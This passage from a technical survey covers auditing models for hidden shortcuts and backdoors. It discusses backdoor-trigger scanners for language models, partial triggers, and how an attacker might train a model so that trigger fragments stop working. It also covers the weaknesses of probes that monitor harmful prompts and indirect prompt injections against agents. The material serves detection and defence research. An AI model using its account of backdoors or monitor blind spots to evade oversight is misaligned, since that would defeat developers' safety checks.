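Microsoft's summary lists further limits. The scanner cannot examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best on triggers that produce a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer has added as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is theirs.

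### Partial triggers

The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments of it sometimes work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each length on new prompts. In the very small Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the fixed reply about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered by fragments. They found no clear link between a model's sensitivity to fragments and its size or training method.

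Some models had apparently learned to respond to one part of the trigger. For one version of Gemma, the vertical bar was enough. This also explains some of the scanner's odd results. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question. Its edit-distance similarity to the planted trigger was only 0.07, but it worked every time.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* describes a similar division within triggers for BERT. One token produces most of the effect, some neighbouring tokens strengthen it, and others make no difference. An auditor who has found a working string should therefore shorten it piece by piece to see which part is necessary. In the Llama example, this would show that the question is irrelevant.

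Partial triggers make a backdoor easier to find, so a careful attacker would try to stop them from working. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could teach a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Step 3, which only tries sequences of three fixed lengths, would then have to produce the whole trigger.

### Comparison with other scanners

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models with the fixed reply. BAIT looks for the planted output. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models do so more easily.

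| Model | Number poisoned | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan received the exact planted reply. The advantage over BAIT is smaller and less certain. BAIT's percentages do not match whole numbers of models (43 percent of six is 2.6), so its results may come from a slightly different set of models. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the planted reply, and it needed another language model to judge which looked suspicious.

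All these models came from the developers of one of the three scanners, who had designed their method around the same kind of backdoor. BAIT had done much better on its own developers' models. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner also fail for different reasons, because BAIT does not need the model to reproduce its training data and Microsoft's scanner does not need to reconstruct the reply, so an auditor with enough time could run both.

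### Triggers that the model has not memorised

A trigger defined by its meaning is harder to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised it. All their backdoors respond to what a prompt means, for example a user's obsession with Harry Potter, and only about 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger.

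Both features make the scanner's task harder. With fewer poisoned examples, fewer samples will contain the trigger. Even if several samples express the same obsession, they may use different words, so step 2 will not find a common string. A person or a language model could still notice the shared subject, but the scanner has no step that looks for one.

Haselhorst and colleagues report that activation-matched finetuning, their method of comparing a suspect model with an imitation, can strengthen the weak evidence from memorisation. The two approaches may therefore work better together than alone, at least when the trigger has no fixed wording.

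### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A part of the model that reacts to a trigger may have little influence on what the model does next. *LLM Forensics* tested this with sparse autoencoder features in the Gaperon models, which switch to French after one Latin phrase and to German after another.

The researchers looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary requests to translate something into the target language or in random samples from the training data. Without the translation requests as controls, a feature for French output would look like a feature for the trigger.

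They then set the selected features to zero on prompts with the trigger, to see whether the language switch disappeared. They also added a feature's direction to the hidden states on prompts without the trigger, to see whether it caused the switch.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the output of an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.0. But adding it made only 1 percent of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features from that layer's output did not reduce the language switch. Features of the full hidden state, which combines the contributions of all layers up to that point, detected the trigger almost as well and also controlled the behaviour. Adding one of them made 89 percent of ordinary prompts continue in French, and removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that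 continued in French from 82 to 3 percent.

Stopping the behaviour was sometimes much easier than causing it. For the German trigger, removing features from the hidden state reduced the rate of switching to German from 92 percent to zero, but adding them one at a time almost never produced German. The researchers suspect this is because the model saw very little German in training. A feature may therefore contribute to a behaviour even if adding it does not cause that behaviour.

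These results suggest that an attention feature that is active whenever the trigger appears could serve as an alarm, even if changing the feature has no effect. To disable the backdoor, a developer would have to find features that do affect it when changed. Similarly, only blocking an attention head shows how much the backdoor depends on it.

Unlike a typical auditor, the researchers knew the trigger throughout. To approximate an audit, they also trained autoencoders on text with every example of the trigger removed. Some of the resulting features could still switch the model's language, with success rates of 91 percent for French and 93 percent for German. But such a feature only shows that the model can write French or German. To find out which features respond to the trigger, the researchers still had to compare prompts with and without it.

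## How does an audit establish that a suspected cue changes decisions?

A highlight, a vocabulary search or a scanner can only suggest that a classifier depends on a cue. To confirm this, an auditor has to change the cue and see whether the decisions change. One changed decision proves little, because almost any edit changes some decisions. The auditor also has to consider what the cue means in each text, since a phrase that misleads the classifier in one review may be good evidence in another.

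### From suspicion to finding

A thorough audit takes six steps:

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "The classifier relies on numbers" is too vague. "Changing '3/10' to '8/10' makes the classifier more positive even when the number is not a rating" is testable.
2. Make counterfactual edits that change only the cue, in many texts.
3. Make control edits in the same texts, changing something similar that should not matter, and compare the effects.
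4. Test the classifier on unedited texts in which the cue and the correct label disagree.
5. Repair the classifier.
6. Repeat the tests, and include versions of the cue that played no part in the repair.

The auditor should measure both how much the score changes and how often the label changes, since label changes show how much the effect matters in practice. Reward models give scores instead of labels, so for them the auditor can count how often an edit changes which of two responses scores higher.

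Suppose a website sorts reviews of films and television series, and accepts written ratings as evidence. "3/10" is then a legitimate cue in "lovely acting 3/10" but not in "part 3/10 of a wonderful series". The auditor collects 200 reviews in which "3/10" is a rating, 200 with "part 3/10" and 200 with "episode 3/10", and changes the number to "8/10" in all of them. The control edit changes a year, such as 2014 to 2019. These are invented results:

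| Reviews | Edit | Average change in the logit | Decisions changed | Decisions changed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "3/10" to "8/10" | +2.9 | 31% | 30% |
| "Part 3/10" | "3/10" to "8/10" | +2.2 | 22% | 3% |
| "Episode 3/10" | "3/10" to "8/10" | +2.1 | 21% | 17% |
| "Part 3/10" | Year (control) | +0.1 | 2% | 2% |

The 31 percent for ratings is reasonable because a reviewer who gives 8/10 probably liked the film, but the 22 percent for "part 3/10" is a fault because a part's number is unrelated to its quality. The control edit suggests that any small change to a number would produce about 2 of those 22 points, so about 20 are due to the cue.

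The auditor applies both edits to the same 200 "part 3/10" reviews, so their effects can also be compared review by review. Suppose 42 decisions change only under the cue edit, 2 only under the control edit and 2 under both. If the two edits were equally likely to change a decision, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 2 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion audits.

The audit next checks unedited texts. Suppose the classifier labels 24 percent of favourable reviews containing "part 3/10" as negative, but only 6 percent of those containing "part 8/10". In that case, the fault affects real reviews and is not a side effect of the editing.

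To repair the classifier, the developer adds equal numbers of positive and negative reviews with phrases like "part 3/10" and retrains it. The last column of the table shows that this works for "part" and barely affects the classifier's legitimate use of ratings. But "episode 3/10" still changes 17 percent of decisions. The classifier has apparently learned only that the word "part" cancels a rating, and an auditor who repeated only the original test would have missed this.

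Control edits need to be chosen as carefully as cue edits. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe that detects malicious text on the screen of an AI agent. They decided in advance that the probe's AUROC for attacks had to exceed its AUROC for harmless on-screen text by at least 0.20. The probe passed easily for visible text, with 0.998 against 0.537. But the harmless text matched the attacks only in position and shape. It differed in length and looked less like instructions, and the probe may have responded to either difference.

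### Negations, identity terms and ratings

Three well-known cases show why each of these steps matters. In the first, crowd workers helped create the sentence-pair collections SNLI and MNLI by reading a sentence and writing one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. Adding a negation is a quick way to write a contradiction. For example, given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she was not taking money for them.

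In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, although the correct label is supposed to depend on both. It was right on 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35 percent. They then tested networks that saw both sentences. On SNLI, the best network was right on 93.4 percent of the pairs the one-sentence classifier had labeled correctly, but on only 72.7 percent of the rest. Some of the rest may just be harder, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference.

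Ordinary test sets hide this problem because they contain few texts in which the cue and the label disagree. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found only 1,521 pairs with a negation word and the label "entailment" among 206,175 MNLI training examples. A random test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about seven of them, too few to affect overall accuracy much. An auditor therefore has to collect such texts deliberately.

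The second case concerns toxicity classifiers. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed that words for social groups, such as "gay", can make a classifier flag harmless comments, because these words are unusually common in the toxic comments it learned from. They summarised the problem with the false positive equality difference,

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|,

where FPR is the share of all harmless comments that the classifier flags and FPRₜ is the same share among comments with the term t. If a classifier flags 5 percent of harmless comments overall, 25 percent of those with "gay" and 11 percent of those with "muslim", the FPED is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. A matching measure, the FNED, covers toxic comments that the classifier misses.

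The third case is the written rating in film reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that deleting the rating flipped far fewer decisions than replacing it with an extreme one. They also tried a milder replacement, subtracting each rating from 10 so that 1 became 9, which flipped 34 percent of decisions.

They also checked which methods would have led an auditor to the ratings. Integrated gradients placed a number among the five highest-scoring tokens in 78 percent of the test reviews, and plain gradients did so in 64 percent. Another method reached 99 percent by finding the training reviews that influenced a decision most and least, then looking for words that distinguish the two groups. It can reveal a cue that the test review does not contain, but it requires the training data. All 100 test reviews contained a rating, which made the cue easier to find than it would be in an ordinary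 sample.

An audit can also use edits to find cues to suspect. Ross and colleagues used a second model to search for small edits that reverse a classifier's decision, then looked for tokens that these edits changed unusually often. Edits that changed the decision to positive tended to remove low ratings from reviews and insert high ones, and edits that changed it to negative did the opposite.

### Probes for harmful prompts

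Similar tests have raised doubts about probes meant to detect harmful requests to a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read only the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token. On new prompts from the collections used in training, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate.

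The researchers also tested the probes on other collections. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each test collection was entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could make only one kind of error on it. The ranges cover the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts missed, HarmBench | Harmful prompts missed, AdvBench | Harmless prompts flagged, Dolly |
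|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 69.5–89.5% | 56.6–87.9% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 92.5–100% | 84.8–99.6% | 4.8–11.0% |

The worst probes classified almost every unfamiliar prompt as harmless, which made them useless as detectors.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. On the familiar collections, these were 84 to 100 percent accurate, mostly above 95 percent. A probe could therefore do well on these collections by using vocabulary, without any information about harm, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the probes did so.

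In the next experiment, a counterfactual edit, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in prompts and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The rewritten prompts are harmless, but the probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of them as harmful. The paper reports this as an accuracy of 8 to 37 percent, though one of its captions wrongly describes the accuracy as high.

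GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their phrasing but not their meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | AdvBench rewrites flagged | After paraphrasing | HarmBench rewrites flagged | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

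This is the paper's best evidence that the probes depended on phrasing, because both versions of each prompt are harmless. It does not show which feature of the phrasing was responsible, since a paraphrase can change the opening words, the word order and the length at once. The experiment also omits a useful control, paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probes had still flagged those, we would know that they used more than phrasing.

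Alarming words also affected the probes' decisions. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues argue that the language models themselves can recognise harm, because the models classified 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts correctly when asked directly. But the reported result covers only four of the original collections. Harmless rewrites or XSTest prompts would have been a harder test.

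### How far the result extends

The probes were trained on only one collection of each kind, so nothing in their training kept them from relying on the style of the harmful collection. They also read only the last token, which had already worked poorly in the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues and of Bajwa and Poesio.

The choice of layer seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues also tried the first and middle layers on three models, but the probes still detected at most 46 percent of the AdvBench prompts. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that probes separate harmful prompts from obviously different ones best in early to middle layers, and from similar harmless ones best in much later layers. A developer who uses easy examples to choose a layer may therefore choose the wrong one for harder examples.

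Accuracy can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose harmful prompts in a new collection score −1, harmless ones score −3, and the probe flags anything above 0. It misses every harmful prompt, even though it scores them all higher than the harmless ones. The developer could fix this with a new threshold, but would need labelled examples from the new collection to set it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports such a shift. The probes used the average of the last eight tokens' hidden states and were trained on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of those in another dataset, OR-Bench.

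The probes' ranking of prompts held up better than their default threshold, though not equally well for all models. On XSTest prompts of a kind absent from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. The probes had learned more than a list of words, but part of what they had learned was how harmful a prompt sounds.

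Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, compared harmful requests with legitimate requests on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Probes for five models were trained on broad collections and had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on them. Their AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones.

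The same probes flagged at most 1.2 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, far below the 40 to 80 percent Wang and colleagues found. Schwarz took the highest value of each hidden-state entry over all tokens, chose a layer for each model and set the threshold differently, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. A probe can evidently pass a test of safe prompts that contain alarming words and still fail when harmless requests share the topic of harmful ones.

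Schwarz also trained new probes on the matched pairs, and these reached 0.98 to 0.995 on pairs held out from training. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, which the original probes had not learned to use. But word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs reached about 0.95, so even carefully matched pairs contained words that indicated the kind of request.

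David and Fomin (2026), researchers at the security company Zenity, give a more optimistic reply in *Prompted to Discriminate*. From 13 collections, they left out one at a time for testing and trained their probes on the rest. With this broader training, the probes ranked unfamiliar attacks well. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81, and it rose to 0.91 when they added an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify that prompt. On two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harm itself.

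Better ranking also doesn't show that a probe is worth having. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared probes with text classifiers on reworded prompts for 15 models. Probes that read the end of the user's request did about as well as classifiers trained on ready-made sentence embeddings, which need no access to the language model.

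### Repairing the classifier

Removing misleading examples from the training data can create a new shortcut. Suppose "no" appears in 70 contradictions, 15 entailments and 15 neutral pairs. If we delete all 70 contradictions, "no" becomes perfect evidence against that label. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend balancing cues across labels. Keeping 15 of the contradictions would make "no" uninformative by itself. Dixon and colleagues balanced identity terms by adding harmless texts that contained them.

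Balancing works only for cues that somebody has thought of. Examples from actual use may cover some of the others. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe performed better when trained on synthetic conversations together with samples resembling actual use than when trained on those samples alone.

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and penalise attributions during training. Frederick Liu and Besim Avci proposed this in 2019. In simplified form, the network minimises

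ordinary loss + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the attribution of an unwanted word j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network has to keep its predictions accurate while giving identity terms attributions close to zero.

However, a word with a low attribution can still have an effect, as "acting" does in the toy classifier. After such a repair, the auditor therefore has to repeat the counterfactual edits instead of recomputing the attribution.

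### Letting people disable features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people decide which features a classifier should ignore. The networks had 30 features in the last hidden layer, each responding to phrases of two to four words. For each feature, the researchers used relevance propagation to produce a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers then judged which label, if any, the phrases supported. If most of them disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers disconnected it from the output and retrained the last layer.

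The first check was whether people's judgements of the word clouds were informative. On Yelp reviews, disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered the F1 score considerably, while disabling the ten they rated lowest slightly improved it.

The next test used biographies of surgeons and nurses from the collection on which EleutherAI's probe attended to gender words. Disabling about 11 of the 30 features reduced the FPED between genders from 0.250 to 0.163 and the FNED from 0.338 to 0.149. Some of the remaining features combined gender with occupation, as in "his surgical expertise", and most workers had judged these relevant. When one annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gender word, the gaps shrank further, and the F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

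On abusive language, the workers' choices increased gender bias. They kept many features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Perhaps the retrained last layer relied more on these features once others were disabled. Disabling every feature with gender words reduced three of the four bias measures across two datasets, but it removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered the F1 score by 4 percent on one dataset and 1 percent on the other.

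The method also helped with a cue unrelated to gender. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. After Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled the features that workers had rejected, the F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. We would expect this pattern if the disabled features had captured shortcuts.

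A person can review thirty word clouds, but BERT's smaller version has 768 features before its output layer, and one feature can combine a useful pattern with a harmful one. In a small user study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that NLP researchers were better at detecting artifacts when they saw influential training examples with highlighted words than when they saw only the examples or only highlights on the test text. This fits the results with word clouds, which also draw on many texts. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps did not lead people to reject faulty classifiers, and each heatmap covered only one image.

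### When one repair leaves another cue

AI agents read emails, files and web pages for their users. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in one of these for the agent to follow. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) audited and repaired probes meant to detect such injections. They used six open models as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications.

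The usual test measures whether a probe can distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text. Without access to the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, almost as high as the probes' scores. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

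They then compared each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment. A "clean twin" came from the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" had the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third contained an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. In familiar applications, the median standard probe flagged 80 percent of the clean twins, 98 percent of the look-alikes and 90 percent of the ordinary instructions.

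To repair the probes, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples. They also tested each addition separately, with a slightly different type of classifier than the standard probe. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged in familiar applications.

| Added to the training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
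|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins made position in the conversation a less useful cue, but the probes still relied on formatting. An auditor who retested only with clean twins would have concluded that the repair had worked. The ordinary instructions are a stricter test because the training data never included any. Even with both additions, the probes flagged a quarter of these instructions.

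The final version was also trained on attacks written as plain text. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of normal texts in the training applications, it caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79 percent for the standard probe. The new type of classifier caught 91 percent without the new training data, so the data accounts for only part of this gain.

In unfamiliar applications, the repaired probe still raised few false alarms, flagging 6 percent of the clean twins and 10 percent of the look-alikes. But at its default threshold it caught only 58 percent of the plain-text attacks, compared with 95 percent for the standard probe.

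The repair also carried over only partly to other formats. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two formats that appeared only in attacks in the training data, which left the formats useful as a cue. In familiar applications, the repaired probe flagged 49 percent of these notices, down from 92 percent without the added data.
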